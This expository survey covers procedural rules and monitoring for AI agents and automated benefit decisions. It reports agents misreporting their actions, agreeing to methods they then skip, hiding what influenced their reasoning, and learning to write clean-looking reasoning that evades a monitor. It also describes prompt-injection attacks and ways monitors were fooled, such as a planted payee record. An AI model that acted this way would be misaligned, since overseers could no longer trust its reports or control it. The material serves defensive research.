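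The steps here must be events rather than days, because the cheaper seats may sell out at noon. The other norm replaces "comparable" with a number, requiring that the price range not differ by more than 30% from the average for the same kind of seat, route and day over the previous five years. An airline could exploit this norm by raising its prices every year, because each increase raises the average. If a seat had cost 100 for five years, the airline could charge 130 the next year, about 138 the year after and about 148 in the third.

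Checking either norm requires the airline's records of when each group of seats sold out, what it charged, and which version of the software it was using. Aler Tubella and colleagues prefer to check only challenged decisions because checking every decision could be slow and expensive. But people who don't complain then get no protection, as happened under Robodebt. An agency could check challenged decisions along with a random sample of the rest. If a challenge reveals a faulty rule, the agency should also look for everyone else it applied that rule to.

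Aler Tubella and colleagues also say that once a regulator accepts the specification, compliance with it should be enough to dismiss a complaint. This would make appeals quicker, but it would also make any gap in the formulas legally binding. For example, a Missouri applicant whose calls all fell just short of the definition of an attempt would lose the appeal. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world. Elsewhere, a person should still consider any part of the complaint that the specification does not cover.

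### Records of the organisation

The cause of a bad decision may also lie outside the case file. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh argue that records must cover the organisation as well as the model, from the first plan for the system to any later investigation. They call a process reviewable if its records let someone assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. The table applies their four stages to the housing agency.

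| Stage | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | why the agency bought the software, the contract, and any legal advice |
| Model building | the data that the developers chose, what they tested, and who approved the result |
| Decision-making | the inputs, the software version, and what the officer saw and did |
| Investigation | audits, complaints, and what the agency changed afterwards |

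The failed visa lottery shows the value of such records. Managers decided to change programs in November 2010, and a single contracting company developed, tested and installed the new one. Senior staff in the Visa Office learned of the change only after the draw failed. None of this would appear in an applicant's file, but the inspectors needed it to explain the failure.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh also insist that an agency record what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the official workflow. The housing agency's manual may require officers to read every submission, while the log shows that one officer opened 300 in an hour, or one every 12 seconds.

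Recording everything would expose tenants' private lives to more people, possibly including the police, and could bury the important entries among thousands of others. Cobbe, Lee and Singh therefore want agencies to choose what to record based on who will need to review it and why. For the housing agency, a sensible minimum would include every event in its formulas, the software version used for each decision, and the name of whoever decided that a tenant's benefit should stop if she doesn't reply.

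## Writing and enforcing procedural rules for AI agents

An AI agent can leave a fuller record of its work than most offices do. The agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions such as "look up a customer" or "issue a refund". The model writes the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, then the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result before the model chooses its next step. That program can log every call, result and message to or from a customer. This log is the agent's case file, the trace to which procedural rules apply. It is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own account because the surrounding program writes it, but it can still omit important information, as Missouri's case files did.

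### A refund rule and two runs

Suppose an online shop wants no refund before the agent has checked the customer's identity and the customer has confirmed. If each log entry is one step, the rule is:

> for every order o and payment method m: always (refund of o to m → (once before (identity check of the owner of o)) and (once before (customer confirms refund of o to m)))

| Entry | Run 1 | Run 2 |
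|---|---|---|
| 1 | customer asks for a refund on order 71 | the same |
| 2 | agent looks up the customer's email; result: customer 12 | the same |
| 3 | agent opens order 71; result: owner 12, paid by card | the same |
| 4 | agent proposes a refund to the card | the same |
| 5 | customer agrees | the same |
| 6 | agent calls refund (order 71, card) | agent calls refund (order 71, gift card) |

A monitor reading either log keeps two lists: the customers whose identity the agent has checked, and the refunds that a customer has confirmed. Entry 2 puts customer 12 on the first list, and entry 5 puts "order 71 to card" on the second. At entry 6, the monitor checks the proposed refund before the tool runs. In Run 1, it finds both the owner and the refund on its lists and allows the call. In Run 2, "order 71 to gift card" is not on the second list, so the monitor blocks the call and returns an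 error. The agent can then ask the customer about the gift card and try again. A rule that required only some earlier confirmation would have allowed the gift card refund in Run 2.

An agent can also satisfy the full rule in form only. In τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, the shop policy lets customers identify themselves by email address, or by name and postcode, which a neighbour may know. The confirmation is even easier to fake. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested rules of this kind on τ-bench, with the agent itself recording the customer's consent by calling a tool that did nothing else. An agent that called this tool without asking the customer would pass. A monitor could check the customer's own messages instead, but someone would have to decide whether "I suppose so" counts as confirmation, because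 the formula can't define "confirms".

### Blocking a call before it runs

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, a system in which developers write rules using terms such as "before" and "after". The rules can also refer to a shop's records, for example to check which card was used to pay for an order. Before each tool call, a logic solver checks whether the run could still satisfy every rule if the call went ahead. If not, the model has to produce a different call.

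Agents with Agent-C obeyed the rules in every test, as blocking guarantees if the formulas are right. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed them in 93% of ordinary shop tasks and 70% of airline tasks, although its instructions included the policy. In 17 shop tasks where the customer pushed for something forbidden, it obeyed the rules in only four and did the intended harm in five. Agent-C also raised the share of ordinary shop tasks that this model completed from 77% to 80%. But this measure counts a task only if the agent also obeyed the rules, so it does not show how many tasks blocking kept the agent from completing. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, ordinary tasks took 44% longer on average with Agent-C than without any guard.

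Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the formulas from the shop's policy. In ordinary tasks, its formulas worked as well as the hand-written ones. But in their published example, the generated rule for opening a customer's profile requires only that someone has identified herself, not that the profile is hers. It would therefore let one customer see another's profile, which the hand-written rule prevents. Ordinary tasks rarely expose such a gap because most customers ask about their own orders.

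A shop can write its rules once, but a personal assistant gets a different task each time. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. This model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so instructions hidden in an email cannot influence it. The policy is a regular expression that describes the permitted sequences of calls, with added conditions on the data. For "Pay my Acme invoice", it could require the agent to list the invoices and then make one payment, to Acme, for an amount on that list. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list, the model writes the rest of the policy after the agent has fetched the list.

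Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy still permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of short office, travel and banking tasks, the policies ruled out 93 to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on which of four models wrote them. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83 to 87%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and attacks that misuse the tools each task needs, the policies ruled out 62 to 85%. Over four-fifths of the attacks that got through were about content. In one, the attacker wanted a summary of interview feedback to call a rejected candidate a "strong hire". A rule can limit the agent to writing that one file, but no rule about tool calls can determine whether the summary is true.

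When there was no attacker, agents with a policy completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents without one. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Over 388 runs, the system blocked 54 calls, and the agent followed only 17 of these with a call that the policy allowed. Writing a policy took 43 to 148 seconds on average, which is long for a task that takes less than a minute.

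### False alarms when nobody can approve

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how well such rules work by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an established monitor. MonPoly uses metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits and variables such as o and m in the refund rule. Five general rules each required earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings.

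On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. If one run in a thousand contained a successful attack, the monitor would raise over 400 false alarms for every correct alarm. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using these rules to choose which runs a person should review, not for blocking.

They trace the false alarms to the logs. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start of the run, so nobody can approve anything the agent does later. A rule such as "no payment without approval" therefore forbids every payment, and in the banking tasks the rules fired in 79.2% of the harmless runs. In τ-bench, customers reply about seven times per run, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. The agent makes a change in 88.7% of the runs,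 so about four in ten of the runs with a change lack such permission. In those runs, either the agent did not wait for permission or the customer gave it in words that the search did not recognise.

The monitor also recognised approvals by keywords in tool names, which can make it miss attacks. In one run from STAC, a collection that contains only attacks, an agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted something. The monitor counted the call as an approval, so the deletion rule did not fire.

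A rule that uses the data does better. For bank transfers, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about payments with one that fires only if the payee has never appeared in the user's account records:

> for every payee p: always (transfer to p → once before (p appears in the account records))

False alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, and the share of successful attacks detected fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. But the monitor accepted any text formatted like an account record as genuine. When the researchers planted one line naming the attacker as an earlier payee, the alarm disappeared in 94% of the runs that had triggered it. They fixed this by making the monitor accept a payee only if it came from a lookup the agent had made. This stopped all the planted lines and added no false alarms, though it would not help if the attacker controlled the bank's lookup tool.

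Kekatos and colleagues propose that each log entry have twelve fields, including the time, the recipient, the source of the data, and a number linking an action to its approval. None of the three attack collections they examined records the time of each event, so they could test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" only on logs they wrote themselves.

### Scoring a procedure and training on the score

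A monitor that blocks calls gives a yes or no for each one. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give the whole run a score. Their language is based on first-order temporal logic for finished traces, and each rule has a weight:

> score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules ÷ total weight of all the rules)

If the refund rule has weight 3 and three minor rules have weight 1 each, an agent that breaks only the refund rule scores 0.5. With thirty minor rules, it would score 0.91 for the same conduct. A high score therefore cannot replace rules that an agent must never break.

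Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks in which the agent had to call simple arithmetic tools in a prescribed order. Models often reached the right answer without following the procedure, or followed the procedure and got the wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but met only 15% of the requirements on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had one of the highest scores for procedure, 0.874, but gave the right answer in 43% of runs.

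They also used the rules to intervene. In one version, the system blocked a wrong call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. This raised the scores of five models, one from 0.596 to 0.867, and slightly lowered those of two strong ones. A stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models scored lower with this version than with no intervention, since they could no longer recover from a mistake. In a shop, ending a run could also leave a customer with a cancelled order and no refund.

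Finally, they used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Half of the reward came from the score, a quarter from the right answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference solution. On the full set of tasks, the average score rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and the share of right answers from 13% to 57%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50 to 9. The model also improved on kinds of procedure that were not in its training. Because the reward combined three measures, the gain in right answers does not show what training on procedure alone would achieve. Nobody knows yet whether these gains carry over to large models or to tools that sometimes fail.

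| System | Language | Use | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | "before", "after" and similar statements | blocks | no broken rules in any test | 44% more time with one model |
| Sapien | regular expressions with conditions on data | blocks | ruled out 93–95% of attacks on short tasks, 62–85% on long ones | up to 5 of 97 tasks; 43–148 seconds per policy |
| MonPoly with five general rules | first-order temporal logic with time limits | measures | fired in 70.1% of successful attacks | fired in 29.3% of harmless runs |
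| AgentLTL | first-order temporal logic for finished traces | measures, blocks, trains | warnings raised the scores of 5 of 7 models | warnings lowered 2 scores; ending runs lowered 3 |

The results in the table are not comparable because the tests differ in tasks, models and attackers. All four systems judge one run at a time. Elkoussy and Perez note that their language cannot express hyperproperties, which are properties of sets of runs, so a shop that wants to know whether its agent treats similar customers alike needs a separate check.

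### Completed tasks that broke a rule

Agent benchmarks mostly count completed tasks. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) asked how many of those successes an employer would accept after reading the transcript. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, has four integrity checks, and a run passes a check only if no step violates it.

| Check | What must match | A violation in the shop |
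|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | actions and the shop's rules | refunds a gift card that the customer did not confirm |
| Policy faithfulness | statements about the rules and the actual rules | tells the customer about a fee that does not exist |
| Execution consistency | claims about actions and the tool calls | writes "I have refunded you" without a refund call |
| Data faithfulness | stated facts and the results of the tools | invents a delivery date |

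They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 did best, completing 79% of shop attempts and 60% of airline attempts. But 27% to 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and type of task. No model completed more than 24% of the tasks properly in all four attempts.

Those percentages cover more than broken procedural rules. Cao and colleagues also disqualified runs in which the agent ignored a customer's stated preference or left a direct question unanswered, which makes six checks in all. GPT-5 carried out the checks, and with six of them even a good judge produces many false alarms. If it wrongly failed 5% of faultless runs on each check, and these errors were independent, it would disqualify:

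> 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

of the faultless runs, which is close to the lowest rate in the study. The higher rates are harder to explain in this way. The researchers also read 131 of the disqualified successes themselves. Such reading can expose false alarms, but it can't find violations that the judge missed.

GPT-5 judged the transcripts of all three models, including its own, which breaks the neutrality rule whether or not it was lenient. The direction of any bias is unknown. GPT-5 might overlook a misreading of the policy because it misreads the policy the same way. Adding a second judge from another company and human readers who do not know which model wrote which transcript would make the comparison between models more convincing.

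### Agents that agree to a method and use another

An instruction can also come from the user. An auditor may tell an agent to open fifty files one at a time, because a summary of all fifty together could miss something. In Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, agents received instructions of this kind, and the tool-call log showed whether they followed them. The gap in the title is a difference between two rates:

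> compliance gap = share of runs in which the agent agrees to the method − share in which it uses the method

Six models each had ten sessions with the file-reading task under default conditions, and none ever followed the method, although Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it all ten times. Compliance varied widely by task, from 0% for reading files one by one and 4% for masking personal data to 97% for keeping an audit trail. When Shin removed the tools that let an agent process files in bulk, compliance with the file-reading method rose from 0% to about 75%. A shop or an agency may therefore be able to improve compliance simply by withholding the tool that makes the shortcut possible.

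The study comprises 2,031 sessions in 13 experiments, but the samples behind particular claims are small. A result of zero out of ten is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to 26% for any one model. The paper also reports that all six models had 0% compliance across 1,380 sessions and five types of task, which is hard to reconcile with 97% compliance on one of those types. A single author devised the tasks, measures and theorems, so replication by another group would be especially valuable, and the published code and tasks make it feasible.

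The six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages do not reliably indicate how current models behave. AgentLTL tested models from 2026, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, and still found skipped or reordered steps, but it did not record whether the agents had promised anything. The newest models in any of these studies, including Claude Opus 5, were used only in the tests of Sapien, which did not examine whether agents keep to a method they have agreed to.

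According to the first of Shin's two theorems, a gap is inevitable if training rewards a model for its text without observing its behaviour. Such training gives the model no reason to do what it promised, but that alone does not give it a reason to do otherwise, so the conclusion also requires the assumption that the promised method takes more effort. The theorem does not apply if the reward depends on observed behaviour, as it does in AgentLTL.

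The second theorem holds that no reader, human or machine, can detect the gap from the text alone. It relies on the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. If an observer sees only the text, then:

> information that the verdict contains about the behaviour ≤ information that the text contains about the behaviour

The inequality is correct, but it rules out detection only if the text contains no information about the behaviour, and it often contains some. If an agent identifies an incorrect total in file 37, for example, something must have read that file. Shin's own benchmark uses errors planted in files to check that the agent did the work.

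In one experiment, nine people read only the agents' text and identified none of 15 compliant sessions as compliant. Random guessing would have identified about half. This suggests that the readers distrusted nearly everything, so the result does not establish that the text was uninformative.

The practical advice still holds despite these objections. An agent's statement that it read every file is weak evidence that it did, just as a standard letter saying "we have considered your submission" is weak evidence that anyone opened the submission. A reviewer can settle the question by checking the log wherever the tool calls reveal the method.

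### Rules that need a model to judge them

A program can check who did what, in what sequence, with which order number and by what deadline, but not whether a customer's message amounts to consent, whether the agent described the refund policy correctly, or whether a summary is faithful to its source. A shop with thousands of runs a day will probably use another language model to judge these questions, and that model's mistakes will then affect the monitoring results.

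These mistakes can be harmful if the judge makes every decision. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with DynaGuard, a small model that reads the policy and vetoes tool calls. With Qwen3-32B as the shop's agent, DynaGuard raised the share of ordinary runs that obeyed the rules from 38% to 77%, but the share of tasks completed within the rules fell from 26% to 10%. It also let an agent open a customer's order before any identity check, a violation that a one-line formula would have caught.

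Tiffany and colleagues restrict the judge to narrow questions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a given document, and show it only the texts it needs. The rest of the policy stays in code, so an attacker who fools the judge still cannot get a payment to a stranger approved. The judge can still be too strict. One judge rejected a change to a "standing order" for rent because the bank's records listed it as a single payment.

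A high rate of agreement between a judge and a formula can also be largely due to chance. Elkoussy and Perez wrote a rule that every name, file path and number in an agent's answer must appear in the results of its tools, and compared it with the verdicts of a model judge that read the whole trace. The two agreed on 77.6% of answers. But the rule passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge passed 6.4%, and random verdicts with those pass rates would agree about 75% of the time. The rule passed more answers partly because an answer that refuses to say anything contains nothing to check, and so satisfies the rule.

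A shop that uses a judge should therefore have people label a random sample of runs and measure both kinds of error. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs violate a rule, and the judge catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of the faultless runs. It then reports 18 real violations and 49 false ones, a rate of 6.7% instead of 2%. If the shop knows the two error rates, it can work back to the true figure:

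> (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%

The corrected rate is good enough for comparing this month with last month, but someone still has to read the 67 transcripts to find out which 18 customers to contact.

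## Testing whether an AI model's stated reasons are its real ones

A log can prove that an agent never opened a file it claims to have read, but it cannot show why the agent made its decision. If a language model opens a tenant's payslips and then stops her benefit, the log looks the same whether or not the payslips affected the decision. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before their final answer, and these steps seem to supply the missing reasons. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm might write that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and then add the three sides to get 30.

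A chain of thought is not guaranteed to describe what determined a model's answer. It looks like a statement of reasons because it comes before the answer, uses ordinary words and seems to lead to the conclusion. Models also often solve problems better when they write out the steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds to the triangle question a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model may then write the same steps as before, copy 32 as the total and never mention the hint.

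### Two tests on one benefit decision

Suppose the housing agency has a language model decide Case D. The file contains the payroll figure of 2,400, the tenant's payslips, and a line from the program that investigated her: "Proposed action: stop". The model's chain of thought concludes that the payslips do not show when the job ended, so the payroll figure stands and the benefit must stop. A tester can check this account by rerunning the model on altered files, much as one would check a letter of reasons:

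1. Change the factor that the reasoning treats as decisive. The answer should change.
2. Change a factor that the reasoning never mentions. The answer should stay the same.

The first test follows a definition by Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, under which a chain of thought is faithful if the model behaves as its reasoning implies on both the original and the altered input. Because the model's output varies from run to run, the tester runs each version of the file 100 times. The results might look like this:

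| Version of the file | Runs that end in "stop" |
|---|---|
| Original | 92 |
| End date added to the payslips | 9 |
| Line with the proposed action removed | 14 |
| Tenant's surname changed | 91 |

The reasoning passes the first test, because adding the date reverses the decision in most runs. It fails the second, because removing the proposal also reverses the decision in most runs. The model apparently stops the benefit when the date is missing and another program has already proposed to stop it. The stated reason is therefore real but incomplete. The tenant can learn from it how to save her benefit, but not that the supposedly separate decision-maker relied on the investigator's proposal.

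The second test is too strict if a tester applies it to every fact. The reasoning did not mention the income limit either, and raising the limit to 3,000 would presumably save the benefit, but nobody would call the reasoning unfaithful for omitting a rule that everyone involved knows. Barez and colleagues require a faithful account to disclose all *critical* causes, but no formula determines which causes are critical. The tester therefore has to list the facts whose influence would surprise or mislead a reader, and the test will miss any that the tester does not think to list.

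An agency that has someone read the reasoning instead of doing the reruns may miss unfaithful reasoning. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, looking for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps. They judged 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers unfaithful, so a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful. The experts agreed closely with each other, but they could judge only the text, since nobody can directly observe the reasoning inside the model. The reasoning in Case D skips no step and contradicts nothing, so a reader would probably judge it faithful.

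### Planting a wrong argument

A tester can also leave the file alone and change the reasoning. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, did this with 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law:

1. The model answers the problem normally.
2. The tester places a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's chain of thought, and the model continues from there.
3. A second model identifies which answer each part of the output supports. The parts are the reasoning, the final answer and, if there is one, an explanation between them.

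Han and colleagues call the model faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions:

> consistent stance: in both outputs, each part supports the same answer as the parts before it, or identifies what was wrong with them
>
> causal influence: the planted argument changes the answer that the model's reasoning supports, or the final answer

They count only problems on which the planted argument opposes the model's original view. Otherwise, an unchanged answer would reveal nothing.

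Suppose a model normally concludes that a tenant and her lodger form two households, and the tester plants an argument that a shared kitchen makes them one. If the model follows the argument and answers "one household", it is faithful, even though the answer is wrong. If its reasoning supports one household but it answers "two" without explanation, the answer is right, but the model's stance is inconsistent because something other than the written argument must have produced that answer.

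Across twelve models with downloadable weights, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was the most faithful, on 73% of problems, and Magistral-Small the least, on 26%. Faithfulness was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%). The legal result is mildly encouraging for a benefits office, but it comes from multiple-choice exam questions. Once Han and colleagues allowed for differences between models and tasks, more accurate models were not noticeably more faithful.

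Most failures were inconsistencies in the model's stance after the tester inserted the argument. In the Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models, the inconsistency often appeared at the end, between the reasoning and the explanation or answer. In an agency, the explanation is the letter, which may be all the tenant sees.

As written, the causal condition classes a model as unfaithful if it detects and reports the planted error and keeps its original answer, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. An overseer would want that behaviour, so a low score may partly reflect a model's ability to reject bad arguments. The main finding still holds, because the causal condition accounted for fewer failures than the breaks in stance did. The results do not cover the leading commercial models, whose developers make it hard for outsiders to edit the reasoning.

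### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

Ordinary training scores each answer separately. Pres and colleagues argue that this is why some faults persist. If a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses, each answer may look sensible, and the fault appears only when someone compares the answers given to users with different opinions. The same was true of Cases A and D. Pres and colleagues therefore propose to train on groups of related answers:

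> training goal = ordinary score + λ × average consistency score

The consistency score is 0 if the answers satisfy the required relation and −1 if they do not, and λ sets how much consistency counts. The required relation might be that the answer stays the same whatever the user's opinion, or that the model's behaviour matches its own description. In formal specification terms, this turns a hyperproperty into a training goal.

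One objection is that someone still has to specify the relation. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers fit together is easier than writing the right answer, which is also much of the appeal of procedural specifications. They concede that a model could satisfy the relation by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict, just as a program that stops everyone's benefit is consistent. This is why the formula keeps the ordinary score. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models agree with users more.

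Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried training of this kind. They added cues to questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and ran the model with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning and answer from the run with the cue and predicted what the model would answer without it. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, up to ten times, until the simulator predicted correctly. Hase and Potts then trained the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that did not.

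They scored the result with a measure that a model cannot raise by always blaming the cue:

> score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

If a model's explanations always attributed its answers to the cue, the simulator would flag every answer, influenced or not, and the model would score 0. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12% before, with a false alarm rate below 3%. The training also worked for cues that the model had not encountered before. Instructing a model to reason faithfully helped much less.

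It did not work everywhere. When the simulator predicted answers to related questions in general, its accuracy improved by only about two points, and on two of the four sets the gain came from changes in the answers, not from better reasoning. It also helped less with cues against an answer. With Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer. This limit would matter in a benefits office, where files contain notes such as "letters from this employer are unreliable".

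The training also doesn't remove the influence of the program's proposal. The reasoning in Case D would match the decision if the model either mentioned the proposal or stopped following it. Hase and Potts deliberately aimed only for disclosure and took no position on which evidence a model should use. An agency would want disclosure first, to find out how often the proposal matters, and would then have to remove its influence separately, perhaps by deleting the line from the file.

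### Can imperfect reasoning still help an overseer?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought, without further checks, is not enough to explain a decision. They require the reasoning to be complete, each step to affect the conclusion, and the conclusion to depend on the reasoning. They describe experiments in which researchers planted an answer in the prompt and the models usually adopted it. Of two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

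They also suggest that such gaps may be hard to close because a model computes many things in parallel, while a chain of thought lists steps one at a time. A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal workings found that it added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a more exact calculation. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

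Researchers nevertheless rely on these texts. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and 217 of them used the reasoning as evidence of how a model works or as part of a safety argument. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did so. In law and finance, 3 of 13 did, but that is too few papers to draw firm conclusions about those fields.

The strongest reply, which Barez and colleagues discuss themselves, is that an overseer does not need a complete account. Monitoring for misconduct is useful whenever the reasoning reveals some of it. On difficult tasks, a model may also be unable to reach the answer without writing out the steps, so the text is part of the computation and harder to fake. There is some evidence for this in a current model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, thezvi writes that Argon can often defeat monitoring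 of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but then does worse on hard tasks.

How much the reply is worth depends on what the overseer infers from reasoning that looks clean. Suppose 100 of the agency's 1,000 decisions depended on the program's proposal, and the model mentions the proposal in a quarter of those and in no others. An officer who reads the reasoning finds 25 decisions to reopen, which is well worth the effort. Of the 975 that look clean, 75 still depended on the proposal:

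> 75 ÷ 975 ≈ 7.7%

The risk for a decision with clean reasoning is therefore hardly lower than the original 10%. With the best rates Hase and Potts achieved, 87% detection and 3% false alarms, the officer would find 87 of the 100 and raise 27 false alarms, and the risk among the rest would fall to about 1.5%. So the reply supports reading the reasoning, but clean reasoning isn't enough to clear a decision unless someone has measured the detection rate for that kind of influence.

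Human officers rationalise their decisions too, so one might also object that faithfulness is too much to ask of a model. Barez and colleagues answer that people can check an officer's account against documents and other evidence, but often accept a chain of thought without such checks. A model is also easier to test in one respect, because the agency can run it on the same file with and without the program's proposal. An officer who has read the proposal cannot decide the case again as if she had not.

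### Rewarding and penalising the reasoning

Training a model to stop writing objectionable reasoning can leave the harmful behavior in place. Barez and colleagues report that Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) made the training reward depend partly on a monitor that read the model's reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the models had improved.

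Penalising the reasoning can backfire. For example, suppose honest work on a task earns 0.5 points on average, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning a shortcut loses 1.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1 |

With the penalty, the model scores higher for honest work than for a shortcut it discloses, but it scores highest for a shortcut it doesn't mention. If the developer could detect the shortcut in the model's actions and deduct the point there, the model would gain nothing by staying silent. Similarly, if an agency disciplined every hearing officer who wrote "I relied on the computer's recommendation", officers would soon stop writing that sentence, but they might still rely on the recommendation.

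Ignoring the reasoning during training is not a complete solution either. Han and colleagues compared versions of two small models from before and after reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers and the right format. Faithfulness fell from 60% to 46% in one model and from 61% to 51% in the other. They also scored the output of four DeepSeek models with a common reward for step-by-step reasoning. Outputs with an inconsistent stance scored slightly higher on average (0.67) than consistent ones (0.63).

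Hase and Potts also rewarded the reasoning, but their reward depended on whether the text could be used to correctly predict what the model did in another run. A model that left out a decisive cue therefore usually received a lower reward. An agency that trains a model on its stated reasons should use this kind of reward, and keep some cues out of training to test whether the model discloses those too.

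The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before release, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Overseers may therefore have less information to rely on in future.

### Faithful reasons that justify nothing

The legal duty to give reasons requires more than faithfulness, and the tests check faithfulness only for the factors that someone chose to change. They provide little evidence about whether the reason was fixed when the agency decided. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the log will always show them in the right order, but the answer may have been determined before the model wrote any of its reasoning. The tests also don't show that a tenant could understand the reasons, since the simulator that predicts so well from them is another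 language model.

Tests of whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones don't measure whether those reasons justify its answer. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before the training, gpt-oss-120b answered no and called the matter minor. Afterwards, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, then wrote that it would adjust its response to her opinion, and answered no. The new reasoning is far more faithful, since the model does answer yes when she gives no opinion. But her opinion is no better a reason for answering no than it was before the training.

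Lawyers would see the same difference in Case D. Suppose the model wrote, "The payslips lack a date, and the program has proposed to stop the benefit, so I will stop it." This reasoning could pass both tests, but the agency would still have to decide the case again, because a program's proposal to stop a benefit is not a legal ground for stopping it.

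## Procedural requirements in AI training and model specifications

The housing agency can have an officer decide Case D again, but the developer of a language model must decide in advance how the model should behave in millions of cases that nobody will review. Developers often can't write down what a good answer is, and they disagree about it. They could instead specify how the model should reach its answers. They face this choice first in training, when they decide what to reward, and again when they publish a description of how the model should behave.

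### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm, and writes that the third side is 5 + 12 − 4 = 13 cm. The method is invalid, but the total of 30 cm is correct. Under outcome supervision, the grader gives full marks because it checks only the total. A grader using process supervision scores each step and rejects the first one.

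*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using primary-school word problems. Both produced about the same share of right answers, and feedback on final answers needed less labelling. Getting sound reasoning as well required feedback on the steps, or a scoring model that had learned to imitate such feedback. In the best results, 3.4% of right answers had faulty reasoning, down from 14.0% in earlier work.

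Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps, and a scoring model learned from the labels to estimate the chance that each step is correct. It then rated whole solutions:

> score = chance that step 1 is correct × chance that step 2 is correct × … × chance that the last step is correct

A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, and lowering one step to 30% reduces the score to 0.25. When the step-scoring model selected one of 1,860 solutions to each problem, its selection was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers.

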